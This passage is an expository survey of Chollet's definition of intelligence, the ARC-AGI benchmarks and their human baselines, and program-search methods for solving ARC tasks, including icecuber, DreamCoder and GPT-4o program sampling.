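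Nobody would choose such a language, and Gurevich accepts that one could pick a language with as little built-in information as possible. But a less contrived language could already contain the 90 bits B started with, as one with grid operations might if B were a program that solves grid puzzles. The whole solution would then take only 10 bits. B's priors would fall to 0, its experience would rise to 1, its difficulty would become 5/10, and its score would rise from 0.05 to 0.5. The formula doesn't count priors that are built into the reference language, so choosing the language means deciding which priors to leave out.

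Legg and Hutter's measure has the same problem, as *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) and *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) point out.

Chollet's task values are openly subjective, and they can change which system ranks higher. Suppose there is a second task, on which A scores 0.1 and B scores 0.4. If the two tasks are equally valuable, A has the higher average, but if the second is worth three times as much, B does. Any test that combines different questions into one score has to weight them somehow, so I don't think this counts heavily against Chollet in particular. Legg and Hutter avoid choosing weights task by task, but their choice of reference computer also determines the weights, though less visibly.

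The formula also doesn't count how much computing a system uses. A system that tries a trillion programs before finding one that works scores the same as a system that finds it at once, if their priors and experience are the same. Pfister and Jud make this point about o3, an OpenAI model that solved 87.5% of Chollet's puzzles at an estimated $3,460 each. With less computing, it solved 75.7% at about $20 each. Chollet's formula would rank the expensive run higher because it solved more, which seems strange for a definition based on efficiency.

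Chollet acknowledged that he was measuring only efficiency with information, and that a measure could also count computation, time, energy and risk. Legg and Hutter think that adding these would be a mistake. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, they argue, nobody would call it more intelligent just because its brain is smaller. The same argument could be made against Chollet's treatment of priors, since we don't usually think less of someone's intelligence for having been born with a useful instinct. He would answer that people are born with much the same instincts, so these cancel out when we compare people with each other, but not when we compare a person with a program.

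The paper also words its definition of generalization difficulty backwards. Chollet describes it as the fraction of the solution that the shortest training-time program "explains", but his formula gives the fraction that the program *fails* to explain. If the training-time program contains the entire solution, difficulty is 1 by the verbal definition and 0 by the formula. He must have meant the formula, because he goes on to say that difficulty is zero when the shortest training-time program already does well enough in evaluation.

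### Human beings as the reference point

The formula averages over a "scope" of tasks without specifying which tasks belong in it. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) adopts Chollet's definition and describes it as not centred on humans. That is a fair reading of the formula alone, but Chollet thought that AI researchers should aim for human-like intelligence and measure their progress against people.

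His reasons begin with the no-free-lunch theorems, which apply to people as much as to machines. People have strong intuitions about shapes in two and three dimensions but almost none about four. They can easily see the shortest route through a set of points but are very bad at finding the longest, although the blog post notes that the two problems are basically the same for a computer. The post compares intelligence to physical fitness, which clearly exists but would be zero for every human if we defined it as performance at an average place in the solar system.

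Legg and Hutter would accept the equivalent result for intelligence. They say that much of the human brain is specialized for processing information from the senses, and that people might not have much more universal intelligence than some machine learning algorithms. They treat this as an empirical question. Chollet's view is that a measure that could rank people below a simple algorithm probably doesn't measure what we care about.

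Legg and Hutter also object that a program built from special-purpose tricks can do well on human tests, as Sanghi and Dowe's did. Chollet agrees, which is why he wanted a new test. But a human-centred scope makes the problem harder to avoid, because developers can study people's well-documented interests and basic assumptions.

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, agree with Chollet that people are specialized and that the thing to measure is how fast a system adapts to new tasks. They object to his calling human intelligence "general" in a limited sense, which they consider a contradiction in terms. They give the example of Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human chess player ever. He is bad at chess by the standard of ordinary chess software, and we call him good because the rest of us are much worse.

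Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk reply that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In their view, the brain is general in the way that a universal computer is, because it could learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has enough of these, so people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. Chollet could agree with that too. The dispute over the word "general" has little effect on the measurement, because Goldfeder and colleagues' own proposal covers anything important that people can do, along with useful things they can't, and someone still has to decide what is important.

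### Other definitions of intelligence

Pfister and Jud keep Chollet's distinction between skill and intelligence but drop humans as the reference point. They define an agent as more intelligent if it can achieve more diverse goals in more diverse worlds, more efficiently and with less knowledge. They would test it in worlds it knows nothing about, never using the same world twice. In one, it might have to build a shelter for astronauts on Mars. In another, it might control an alien body and have to produce a chemical element on a gas planet in a four-dimensional universe. Built-in human assumptions would often hinder an agent in these worlds. Pfister and Jud worry that a human-centred test encourages developers to build in human skills, and that it leaves out places where those skills are of little use, such as deep space or the world of bacteria.

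Pfister and Jud are right that researchers can score an agent in a world that no human being understands, as long as the goal is measurable. But they leave it to later research to work out how to measure efficiency and diversity, and how to trade one off against the other. Their definition also still requires assumptions. The worlds must contain regularities, because nothing can learn in a completely random world, and whoever writes the software that generates the worlds decides which kinds of regularity are common. Pfister and Jud admit that the worlds would have to be ones that people can imagine and computers can simulate. Such a test might be broader than Chollet's, but a system could still do well on it by having the right priors for the worlds that the software generates.

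Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, rejects learning efficiency as a definition of intelligence. One of his objections is that children learn better than adults in many studies, so the definition implies that intelligence declines with age. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because psychologists have long thought that fluid intelligence declines during adulthood. Adults often make up for this decline with what they already know, which Chollet's formula would discount.

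Chen makes a better point about learning curves. One student may learn quickly until she has mastered 90% of a subject and then slow down, while another starts slowly and overtakes her at the end. Chollet's threshold determines which student learns more efficiently for any chosen level of skill, but the answer can change with the level, so there may be no single answer overall. Chen also describes Chollet as assuming unlimited data and computing power. On data, this is almost the opposite of Chollet's view, since his formula divides by the amount of relevant data a system has received.

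Gurevich doubts that intelligence, in the everyday sense, is only efficient learning, though he finds it hard to deny that efficient learning is one sign of intelligence. He asked Leslie Valiant, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, about Chollet's definition. Valiant replied that Chollet has a model, but asked what real-world phenomenon it corresponds to. The obvious candidate is fluid intelligence. Psychologists can show that their tests of fluid intelligence predict how people do on other tests, but nobody can show the same for Chollet's formula because nobody can calculate a score with it.

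Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, compares Chollet's definition with one based on performance at a range of tasks and another based on a battery of psychological tests. Aguilera Briones argues that the three definitions describe different quantities, so people can agree completely about what a machine does and still disagree about whether it is intelligent. The paper's example is the claim that AI systems already have general intelligence because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim passed under the definition based on performance and failed under Chollet's.

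That verdict relied on scores from Chollet's puzzles, not on values calculated from his formula. An ARC score is the percentage of tasks that a system solves, and the test does not measure the system's priors or experience, or the difficulty of any task. Chollet tried to control for these by giving only a few examples of each rule, keeping some tasks secret and relying on knowledge that nearly everyone has, but two systems like A and B would still get the same score.

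## The ARC tasks and how people do on them

Chollet designed all 1,000 of the original ARC tasks himself, with occasional help from simple programs. He didn't want a single program to generate them all, because a developer who worked out how it operated could solve every task. The RAVEN matrices came from such a program, and neural networks exploited a regularity in the wrong answer choices it generated.

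Each task has a few demonstration pairs, each an input grid with its correct output grid, and usually one test input for which the solver must produce the output. A grid can be any rectangle from 1×1 to 30×30 cells, and each cell has one of ten colours. In Chollet's original set, the average task has 3.3 demonstration pairs and the typical grid is about nine cells by ten. The task files store colours as digits from 0 to 9, so a program usually receives rows of numbers, while a person sees a picture.

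The solver has to build the output from scratch, starting with its height and width. One wrong cell makes the whole answer wrong, and a task with two or three test inputs counts as solved only if every output is right. A lucky guess is therefore very unlikely. On Raven's matrices a guess has a one in eight chance of being right, but there are 10⁸¹ ways to colour a 9×9 grid.

Chollet allowed three attempts at each test input and, after each one, told the solver only whether it was right. He did this to account for mistakes in filling in the grid and for slightly ambiguous tasks. ARC Prize now gives people and machines two attempts. When it launched the second version of the test, ARC Prize (2025) explained that some tasks are deliberately ambiguous and take two guesses to resolve. A solver who finds two rules that fit the examples can therefore sometimes submit both answers, which slightly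 reduces the problem of underdetermination.

Chollet's 2019 paper mentions 200 hidden tasks, but the competitions from 2020 to 2024 used a private set of 100. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1* and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* give the current sets:

| Set | ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | Who can see the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 400 | 1,000 | Everyone |
| Public evaluation | 400 | 120 | Everyone |
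| Semi-private evaluation | 100, added in mid-2024 | 120 | ARC Prize, and potentially the companies whose models it tests |
| Private evaluation | 100 | 120 | ARC Prize alone |

Companies run their best models on their own servers, so ARC Prize can't test those models without sending them the tasks. It uses the semi-private set for these tests, and uses the private set only for programs competitors submit that run without an internet connection.

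### Solving a task

One of the published training tasks turns 3×3 grids into 9×9 grids. Here is one of its demonstration pairs, with the digit 6 for pink cells, dots for black ones, and extra spaces to make the output easier to read:

```
Input        Output

6 6 .        6 6 .   6 6 .   . . .
6 . .        6 . .   6 . .   . . .
. 6 6        . 6 6   . 6 6   . . .

6 6 .   . . .   . . .
             6 . .   . . .   . . .
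             . 6 6   . . .   . . .

             . . .   6 6 .   6 6 .
             . . .   6 . .   6 . .
             . . .   . 6 6   . 6 6
```

The output is three times as wide and three times as tall as the input, so it's natural to divide it into nine blocks of the input's size. Five of the blocks are exact copies of the input and the other four are black. One rule that fits is to paste the input into these five places: top left, top middle, middle left, bottom middle and bottom right. It reproduces this pair perfectly, but it fails on another pair from the same task, in which 4 stands for yellow:

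```
Input        Output

4 . 4        4 . 4   . . .   4 . 4
. . .        . . .   . . .   . . .
. 4 .        . 4 .   . . .   . 4 .

Each ARC task shows a few pairs of colored grids, usually about three, in which the same rule turns the input grid into the output grid. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new input, choosing the size of the output grid and the color of every cell. An answer counts only if every cell is correct, and the test-taker gets three attempts. "On the Measure of Intelligence" (Chollet, 2019) introduced 1,000 of these tasks: 400 for training, 400 for public evaluation and 200 kept private. "H-ARC" (LeGris et al., 2024) tested 1,729 people on the 800 public tasks. On average, participants solved about 76% of the training tasks and 64% of the evaluation tasks they were given. At least one person solved 790 of the 800 tasks within three attempts.

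             . . .   4 . 4   . . .
             . . .   . . .   . . .
             . . .   . 4 .   . . .
```

This output has only three copies, and one is in the top right, where the first rule would leave a black block. The yellow input has three coloured cells and the pink one has five, so the number of copies matches the number of coloured cells in both pairs. The yellow cells are in the top left, top right and bottom middle of the input, and the copies are in the same places in the output. The rule is therefore to replace each coloured cell with a copy of the whole input and each black cell with a black block. This rule also explains the pink pair, where the five places that had looked fixed were the places of the pink cells.

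Now suppose the solver has to apply the rule to an input with red cells, which are 2 in the file:

```
Input        Output

2 2 2        2 2 2   2 2 2   2 2 2
. . .        . . .   . . .   . . .
. 2 2        . 2 2   . 2 2   . 2 2

. . .   . . .   . . .
             . . .   . . .   . . .
             . . .   . . .   . . .

             . . .   2 2 2   2 2 2
             . . .   . . .   . . .
             . . .   . 2 2   . 2 2
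```

The pink and yellow pairs don't prove this is right, because they also fit a rule that treats pink and yellow grids this way but turns red grids upside down. Hardly anyone would consider that rule, because people trust the puzzle-maker to show what matters, as they do with Bongard's pictures.

The length of the correct rule depends on the programming language. The rule takes one short line in a language that includes the Kronecker product, an operation that replaces each cell of one grid with a copy of another grid multiplied by that cell's value. In a language that can only colour one cell at a time, the correct rule needs several nested loops, and the rule with five fixed places might not be much longer.

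### Core knowledge

Chollet wanted the tasks to rely only on core knowledge, the basic assumptions about objects, agents, number and space that some developmental psychologists, notably Elizabeth Spelke, consider innate. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) say more cautiously that children typically acquire this knowledge before the age of four and that all humans share it.

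| Core knowledge | What the solver assumes | How it appears in the tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | Cells that touch or share a colour can form one thing, which still exists when something covers part of it, and which can affect other things by touching them | Removing stray dots from a shape, sliding a red shape until it meets a blue one, or extending a diagonal line that bounces off an obstacle |
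| Goals | A change can be the result of something trying to reach an end | Drawing a line that turns at obstacles and takes an efficient route to a target |
| Number | Small quantities can be counted, compared, added and subtracted | Finding the most common shape, sorting shapes by size, or repeating a pattern a set number of times |
| Geometry and topology | Shapes have symmetry, direction and size, and can contain one another | Completing a symmetrical pattern, rotating or enlarging a shape, or filling the inside of a closed outline |

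The 3×3 task above uses copying and enlargement, both from the last row. Numbers in the tasks rarely go above ten. Goals are the least certain item on the list. A pair of still grids shows no agent and no passage of time, and Chollet thought a solver could perhaps manage without assuming goals. People, however, find it natural to see the input as the start of a purposeful process and the output as its end.

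The tasks leave out language because knowing a language depends on what a person or machine has had the chance to learn. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* points out that a puzzle in English would be unfair to people who don't know English and to AI systems that haven't trained on a huge amount of text. For the same reason, Chollet excluded real-world common sense and pictures of real objects. A task can represent the number three with three squares, but it shouldn't require the solver to recognize the numeral 3.

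### The weaknesses Chollet listed

Chollet called the 2019 test a work in progress and named five weaknesses:

- It does not measure how hard any task is in the sense of his formula. He hoped to estimate this from how many people fail each task, and then to check whether the estimates matched the formula.
- Nobody had shown that the scores predict anything outside the test.
- A thousand tasks may be too few, and some of them share ideas, so a program might find shortcuts.
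- The scoring is all or nothing, and the solver can't experiment. Chollet would have preferred to let solvers ask for new test inputs until they could reliably answer them, and to score them on how much feedback they needed.
- Psychologists don't fully understand core knowledge, and the tasks may not capture it correctly.

The amount of feedback a solver needs would have been a much better measure of skill-acquisition efficiency than the number of puzzles solved. Chollet also suggested that a program able to solve ARC could learn a wide range of other tasks from a few demonstrations, but he called this claim "highly speculative" and said it could turn out to be completely wrong, especially if the ARC tasks could be solved by shortcuts that don't require intelligence.

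He planned to find such shortcuts by holding public competitions, and the first, in 2020, revealed a large one. The best entry solved only 20% of the private tasks, but *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that 49% were solved by at least one team. Most of the successful entries used brute-force search, trying huge numbers of combinations of grid operations until one reproduced the demonstration pairs. Nearly half the private set therefore seemed to reward computing power.

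They found other problems. Four competitions had used the same 100 private tasks and revealed about 10,000 scores on them. Each score gives away only a little information about the tasks, but a team that keeps whatever changes raise its score can gradually fit its program to them. The public evaluation tasks also seemed easier than the private ones, so a score on one set didn't reliably predict a score on the other. And the most able people could solve more than 97% of the tasks without much effort, so the test couldn't distinguish between them.

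### What ARC-AGI-2 changed

Work on a second version began in late 2021, and ARC Prize released it in March 2025. The new version kept the format and the restriction to core knowledge. ARC Prize removed from the evaluation sets every task that an entry had solved in 2020. It also compared the remaining tasks and discarded redundant ones, counting two tasks as redundant if a single program would probably solve both. It divided the evaluation tasks so that people's average accuracy differed by no more than one percentage point between the public, semi-private and private sets.

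The new tasks generally have larger grids, more objects and more ideas to combine. Chollet and colleagues describe four ways of making a task harder to solve by search:

- Several rules can apply at once. In one task, the solver crops the grid to a framed area, resizes the coloured shapes and fits each one into a hole of the same shape.
- Each step can depend on the last. In another, the solver places objects one after another, and can't tell where the third goes without having placed the second.
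- A rule can depend on context. One task involves stacking shapes at the side of the grid, and the colour of their outlines determines which side.
- A task can define its own symbols. In one, coloured rectangles with holes in them serve as a key, and the solver has to give each larger shape the colour of the rectangle with the same number of holes.

The last kind doesn't break the rule against learned symbols, because a solver can work out what the rectangles mean from the demonstration pairs alone. ARC Prize reported that the reasoning models of early 2025 often applied mirroring or checked for symmetry in such tasks, without treating the shapes as symbols.

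The changes made brute-force search much less useful. The program that won in 2020 scored 17% on ARC-AGI-1's semi-private set and 1.6% on ARC-AGI-2's. Part of this drop was inevitable, since ARC Prize had removed the tasks that this program was known to solve. But many of the replacement tasks were new, and the program solved almost none of those either.

ARC Prize says it aims to find tasks that are easy for humans and hard for AI, and it designed the new ones after studying where existing systems failed. The gap between people and machines at the launch was therefore partly due to how the tasks were chosen. Choosing tasks such as multiplying long numbers could have produced an equally large gap in the machines' favour. The gap shows that machines lacked some ability that people have, but its size is weak evidence of how far apart they were in general.

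ARC-AGI-2 is harder for people too, though it's not clear by how much. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize's paper on the third version, people take about 30 seconds to solve an average task from the first version and about 300 seconds for one from the second. These numbers are hard to reconcile with the human studies. Online workers spent more than four minutes per attempt on the easier half of the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks, including time to draw the answer, while ARC Prize's own testers finished ARC-AGI-2 tasks in an average of 2.7 minutes. This makes a tenfold increase doubtful, but it doesn't show that the newer tasks are quicker to solve, because the two groups worked under different conditions.

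### Testing people on the puzzles

In 2019 Chollet had little evidence about how well people do on the tasks. Three people with high IQs had tried them without talking to one another, and each task was solved by at least one of them. This showed that the tasks could be solved, but not that an ordinary person would find them easy.

Johnson, Vong and colleagues ran the first proper experiment, reported in *Fast and flexible* (2021). They recruited 95 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay, and gave each of them ten tasks from a pool of 40. Participants had three attempts at each task and drew their answers with a simple editor. On average, 83.8% of those who tried a task solved it, though only 38.1% solved the hardest one. The most common score was ten out of ten. People did well at changing colours or filling in shapes, and worse at rotations, flips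 and logical operations.

That average is probably too high for ARC as a whole. The researchers drew their 40 tasks from the training set and left out any with more than one test input or an output larger than 15×15. The winning program from 2020 solved 57.5% of the same 40 tasks, nearly three times its score on the hidden tasks. Its developer could study the training tasks, which may explain some of the difference, but the 40 tasks were probably also easier.

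The participants also wrote down the rules they had found. Fewer people tended to solve the tasks that took longer to describe, with a correlation of −0.50 between average description length and accuracy. Similarly, people found C-test series harder when their programs were longer, though the ARC descriptions were in ordinary English. Chollet kept language and culture out of the puzzles, but people still use both when they solve them. Some participants used ideas unrelated to core knowledge, calling shapes "tetris" pieces, flowers or vessels, and a couple described a cell sticking out of a box as its "tail".

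*H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024) extended the study to all 800 public tasks, with 1,729 people from the same website. Each person received five random tasks, so about ten to twelve people tried each one. The average score was 76.2% on the training tasks and 64.2% on the public evaluation tasks.

| Attempts allowed | Training tasks | Public evaluation tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One | 59.9% | 47.8% |
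| Two | 72.6% | 60.2% |
| Three | 76.2% | 64.2% |

A second attempt helped people a good deal, even though they had learned only that their first answer was wrong. LeGris and colleagues compared them with two systems based on language models, which gained much less from a second attempt. Many people seem to have found a different rule or noticed a mistake. This is some evidence that people revise their hypotheses flexibly, although the two systems date from 2024.

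People took longer on the evaluation tasks, and more of them failed. Larger grids don't seem to be the reason, because output size had almost no correlation with accuracy on those tasks. LeGris and colleagues suspect that the rules are harder to find or to carry out, but they didn't establish this.

Scores varied a lot between people. On the evaluation tasks, 33.8% of participants solved everything they tried and 16.7% solved nothing. About one wrong answer in ten was a copy of a grid already on the screen, which suggests that some people weren't trying very hard. Participants received $10, plus $1 if they had solved one randomly chosen task and explained it adequately, so working harder brought little reward. About a quarter of the people in the evaluation group left some of their tasks unfinished. Counting all the unfinished tasks as failures lowers the average score to 55.9%, and counting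 them all as solved raises it to 68.9%. LeGris and colleagues therefore present the average as a measure of how workers on one website do at a certain rate of pay, rather than of what people *can* do. Of the 800 tasks, 790 were solved by at least one person.

### Explaining the rules in words

A correct grid shows that someone found a rule that works, but not how they thought of it. In *Communicating Natural Programs to Humans and Machines*, Acquaviva, Pu and colleagues (2021) studied this with a two-player game. The describer saw the demonstration pairs and wrote instructions. The builder saw only the instructions and a new input grid, and had to draw the output. The researchers discarded instructions from describers who did not solve the task themselves. The analysis covered 323 people from Mechanical Turk and the 400 training tasks.

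For 88% of the tasks, at least one set of instructions allowed a builder to draw the right answer, so most ARC rules can be put into words even though the tasks contain none. But builders succeeded only about half the time on average, and describers could start from earlier instructions for the same task that had passed the researchers' check.

The instructions resemble computer programs in some ways. People wrote things like "keep going until", which corresponds to a loop, and checked conditions such as whether a box was blue. But they also told the builder what to pay attention to and how to check the result, which programmers do much less. Among the phrases that Acquaviva and colleagues examined, such guidance was roughly as common as instructions about what to do. Describers seem to have expected their instructions to be ambiguous and tried to steer the builder towards the right interpretation,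 much as a puzzle-maker does by choosing good examples.

About half the phrases mentioned objects, which supports Chollet's decision to put objects first in his list. But most of the operations on objects were visual changes such as recolouring or copying, and only 5% involved physical interaction. So the tasks often use the idea of an object but rarely test what people know about how objects push, block or support one another. Acquaviva and colleagues think this may be because still grids are better suited to showing visual changes.

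### Two human baselines

ARC Prize tested 407 people on ARC-AGI-2 tasks in person in San Diego between November 2024 and May 2025, in 90-minute sessions. It paid them $115 to $150 for coming and another $5 for each task they solved. Their jobs and their experience with programming, mathematics or puzzles had no clear relationship to how well they did, which Chollet and colleagues take as evidence that the tasks don't depend on specialized knowledge. Across all the candidate tasks, 62% of attempts at a test input succeeded.

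ARC Prize then kept a task only if at least two people had solved at least one of its test inputs within two attempts. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) says that nine or ten people tried each task on average. When ARC Prize writes that humans can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-2, it means that every task passed this check, which was guaranteed because it removed the tasks that failed.

A group can together solve every task even if no member does well alone. Suppose ten people try each task, and each has an independent 50% chance of solving it. The chance that nobody solves it is 1/1,024, and the chance that exactly one person does is 10/1,024. About 98.9% of the tasks therefore have at least two solvers. Removing the others leaves only tasks that at least two people solved, but the average person still scores about 50%. The same happened with programs in the 2020 competition, where the best entry solved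 20% of the private tasks and all the entries together solved 49%.

The announcement of ARC-AGI-2 made the two human baselines easy to confuse. A row in its score table labelled "at least 2 humans" listed 98% for ARC-AGI-1 and 100% for ARC-AGI-2. Chollet and colleagues explain that two people took the private ARC-AGI-1 tasks and together solved all of them, scoring 97% and 98% individually, so the 98% is one person's score. The 100% for ARC-AGI-2 is a group result that no individual is known to have matched. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that "a panel of 10 experts" had reached 100%, although the testers were members of the public.

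The next row of the table gave average human scores of 64.2% for the first version and 60% for the second. The table was supposed to show scores for two attempts, but 64.2% matches the *H-ARC* result for three. With two attempts, the *H-ARC* average is 60.2%, almost the same as the figure for the second version. These averages don't show that the two versions are equally hard, because the *H-ARC* participants worked online for little reward, while the ARC-AGI-2 participants worked in person for $5 per solution, and the ARC-AGI-2 average leaves out the tasks that almost nobody solved.

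ARC Prize has published more than one human average for the second version. Chollet and colleagues report that people solved 66% of the test inputs they attempted, or 75% when they group the results by task. ARC Prize's download page for the tasks, *Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence v2 (ARC-AGI-2)*, gives 66% for the public evaluation set. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that AI systems should be compared with a human average of 53% or lower. It estimates from a chart that an average of 4.8 people solved each semi-private task and divides this by the nine or ten who tried a typical task.

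The criticism of the 100% figure is right, but the 53% is less certain. If people really averaged 66% on the public set, and the sets differ by at most one point, they should have averaged about 66% on the semi-private set too. That could fit the chart if only about seven people, not nine or ten, tried each semi-private task. Any of these averages may also understate what people can do. The post notes that participants earned more by skipping a difficult task than by persisting with it. ARC Prize counted every task they looked at for more than five seconds as an attempt, so glancing at a puzzle and moving on lowered the average as much as working on it for ten minutes and failing.

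The right baseline depends on the claim. The group's 100% is evidence that people can find the intended answers and that a machine's failures aren't simply due to broken puzzles. The average is better for judging whether a machine does better than a typical person. GPT-6.2's 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 is far above the human average, whichever average one uses. Comparing it with the group's 100% would require giving ten AI systems the same tasks and counting the tasks that at least two of them solved.

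The averages could also be low because some tasks have several equally good answers, so even a perfect solver would sometimes miss the intended one. The post raised this possibility and predicted that no system would ever score above 95%. GPT-6.2 has since scored above 95%, so few of the tasks can be too ambiguous for a solver with two attempts and a good sense of what the puzzle-makers intended.

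## Solving the tasks by searching for a program

People who explain an ARC task in words often write something like a computer program, with loops and conditions, so a machine might solve the task by finding an actual program that does the same job. Computer scientists call this program synthesis, meaning automatic search for a program that meets a specification. In ARC, the demonstration pairs are the specification and the rule is the program. If x is an input grid and y is its correct output, the machine needs a program f for which f(x) = y in every pair. (The main alternative, transduction, is to predict the test output directly without stating a rule.)

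The machine also needs a language to write programs in. Researchers often use a domain-specific language, a small programming language with basic operations for one kind of problem. For ARC, the operations might include rotating a grid, cropping it to its largest shape, or changing one colour to another. The simplest search then has five steps:

1. List the programs in the language, starting with the shortest.
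2. Run each one on the inputs of the demonstration pairs.
3. Discard every program that gets any cell wrong.
4. Choose the shortest of the programs that remain.
5. Run it on the test input and submit the result.

Choosing the shortest program is a crude version of Solomonoff's weighting, with length measured in operations instead of bits.

If the language contains a program that fits the pairs, this search will eventually find one, but it could take a very long time. Suppose the language has 100 operations and a program is a chain of them, each working on the grid that the previous one produced. A computer that tests 10,000 programs a second would need the following times to try every chain:

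| Operations in the chain | Possible programs | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | 1 second |
| 4 | 10⁸ | About 3 hours |
| 5 | 10¹⁰ | About 12 days |
| 6 | 10¹² | About 3 years |

Faster hardware doesn't help much, since a computer 100 times as fast could search chains only one operation longer in the same time. Adding more powerful operations would shorten the chains but increase the number of choices at every step. With 200 operations instead of 100, there are 16 times as many chains of four operations.

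### The program that won in 2020

Johan Sokrates Wind won the 2020 competition on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning contests, with a well-engineered search of this kind. Researchers call his program icecuber, the name he competed under. Bober-Irizar and Banerjee (2024) explain in *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning* that Wind wrote 42 functions that each turn one grid into another, for example by cropping it, recolouring it or filling the inside of a shape. Some have several versions, such as one for each colour, which makes 142 in all.

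The program chains up to four of these functions, which allows about 400 million chains of four. It applies each function to all the task's input grids at once, including the test input, and stores the resulting grids. When two chains produce the same grids, it keeps only one copy. For instance, turning a grid upside down twice gives back the original, so the program doesn't explore further from there. It can end up with as many as ten million sets of grids. If one set matches all the demonstration outputs, the program already has the corresponding test output.

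If no set matches, the program tries to build the output in layers. It picks the stored grids that best match the output cells it hasn't yet reproduced and stacks them, treating some cells as transparent. A rule can therefore combine the results of several chains. Finally, the program ranks its candidate answers by a measure of complexity and submits the best three.

Icecuber solved 20.6% of the private tasks, compared with 52% of the public training tasks (209 of 400) and 40% of the public evaluation tasks (160 of 400). Most of the other systems that Bober-Irizar and Banerjee tested solved two to four times as many training tasks as evaluation tasks. They suggest that icecuber's score on the evaluation tasks is unusually high partly because Wind designed its language around his own solutions to 100 of them. This probably also explains some of the gap between its public and private scores.

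Even the private score casts some doubt on Chollet's claim that developers couldn't prepare for the test. Wind had never seen the private tasks, but his program solved a fifth of them using functions he wrote after studying the public ones. Wind did not think his program had brought general AI any closer. ARC Prize has likewise argued that such a search demonstrates skill but not intelligence.

Chollet's formula supports that verdict because it lowers icecuber's rating for the knowledge that Wind built in. The number of programs that icecuber tries doesn't affect the rating, since the formula doesn't count computing. People also bring knowledge to the puzzles, but it is usually less specific. For example, a child knows that a closed outline has an inside, whereas icecuber has a ready-made function for filling it in.

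### Learning which programs to try

Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *DreamCoder*, describe a system that learns to search more efficiently. They estimate the difficulty of a search as roughly its breadth raised to the power of its depth, where breadth is the number of plausible operations at each step and depth is the number of steps. DreamCoder reduces both, in a cycle with three phases:

- It tries to solve a collection of tasks with the operations it has.
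- It looks for pieces of code that recur in its solutions and adds them to the language as new operations, so that later programs can be shorter.
- It trains a neural network to guess from a task's examples which operations the solution will need. The training data include tasks it has solved and tasks it makes up by running random programs.

The DreamCoder paper's main example is sorting a list of numbers. DreamCoder first learned an operation for finding the largest number in a list, and later used it to build one for finding the *n*th largest. It could then sort a list by taking the largest number, the second largest and so on. This program uses five function calls, and DreamCoder found it in less than ten minutes. Written in the original operations, the same program needs 32 calls, and a brute-force search for it would take more than 10⁷² years.

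The same approach would shorten the three-year search for the six-step ARC program. If the system had learned 20 new operations that reduced the program to three steps, it would have 120³, or about 1.7 million, chains to try, which would take just under three minutes. If it instead kept the original 100 operations but had a network that narrowed the choice at each step to ten, it would have a million chains to try, which would take 100 seconds.

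The gains on real ARC tasks were much smaller. Bober-Irizar and Banerjee gave DreamCoder a language of 77 grid operations, called PeARL, and up to an hour of processor time per task. It tried 3.1 billion programs altogether and solved 70 training tasks and 18 public evaluation tasks, far fewer than icecuber did. In shorter runs, the neural network almost doubled the number of tasks solved, while the learned operations added only a few. Bober-Irizar and Banerjee think the learned operations added so little because PeARL already included powerful ones, which left DreamCoder less to learn.

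The learned operations could even do harm. DreamCoder gave them a high prior probability because they had appeared often in earlier solutions, so it sometimes used them where a simpler operation would have worked. Over time its programs became more complicated and more often gave wrong answers on the test grid. Goodman would have recognized this problem, in which a habit that worked in past predictions leads to the wrong rules.

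The made-up tasks were also too hard at first. They came from random programs so complex that a person couldn't have worked out the rules, and training on them didn't help with real ARC tasks. The network became useful once Bober-Irizar and Banerjee limited the programs to a depth of three operations. A random program with a few of its inputs and outputs counts as a few-shot task, but nobody has chosen the examples to make the rule clear.

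### Language models that write programs

Every ARC rule can be written in Python, a general-purpose programming language, but trying random Python programs would take far too long. For a short function of 200 characters, with about 100 options for each, there are about 10⁴⁰⁰ possibilities. Large language models, which are trained on huge amounts of writing and code to predict the next piece of text, can suggest programs that are much more likely to be relevant than random ones.

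Greenblatt (2024), in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, had OpenAI's GPT-4o write about 5,000 Python programs for each task. He chose the 12 that came closest to reproducing the demonstration outputs, showed GPT-4o what each had produced, and collected about 3,000 attempted corrections. He then submitted the three test outputs that the most programs produced. If enough programs reproduced every demonstration output, he counted only those programs.

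This method solved 50% of a random sample of 100 public evaluation tasks. ARC Prize (2024) later listed a score of 43% on the semi-private tasks and 42% on the public ones. The two scores are close, so GPT-4o's success probably didn't depend much on having seen the public tasks in training.

Doubling the number of programs raised the score by about three percentage points. The corrections raised it more, from 37% to 50%. Greenblatt estimated that reaching 50% without them would have taken 100,000 programs per task. Part of the system's skill also came from Greenblatt himself, who spent six days on the project, much of it on better prompts and better ways of describing the grids in text, because GPT-4o often misread the pictures. Reaching 37% took about 4,000 programs with his best prompt and would have taken about 43,000 with his first.

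Chollet had said that language models don't really learn anything while they are running. Greenblatt argued that his result forces people to give up one of three claims:

- Solving half of these tasks requires at least a little learning on the spot.
- Choosing from a few thousand programs does not count as learning.
- Language models never learn while they are running.

He gave up the last. Choosing one program from 8,000 takes only about 13 bits of information, less than two typed characters, so GPT-4o must have done nearly all the work of finding the program before the selection began. That supports Greenblatt's view that the learning didn't take place during selection. But GPT-4o could have found a good program either by learning from the demonstration pairs or by recalling similar transformations from its training, and the experiment doesn't show which.

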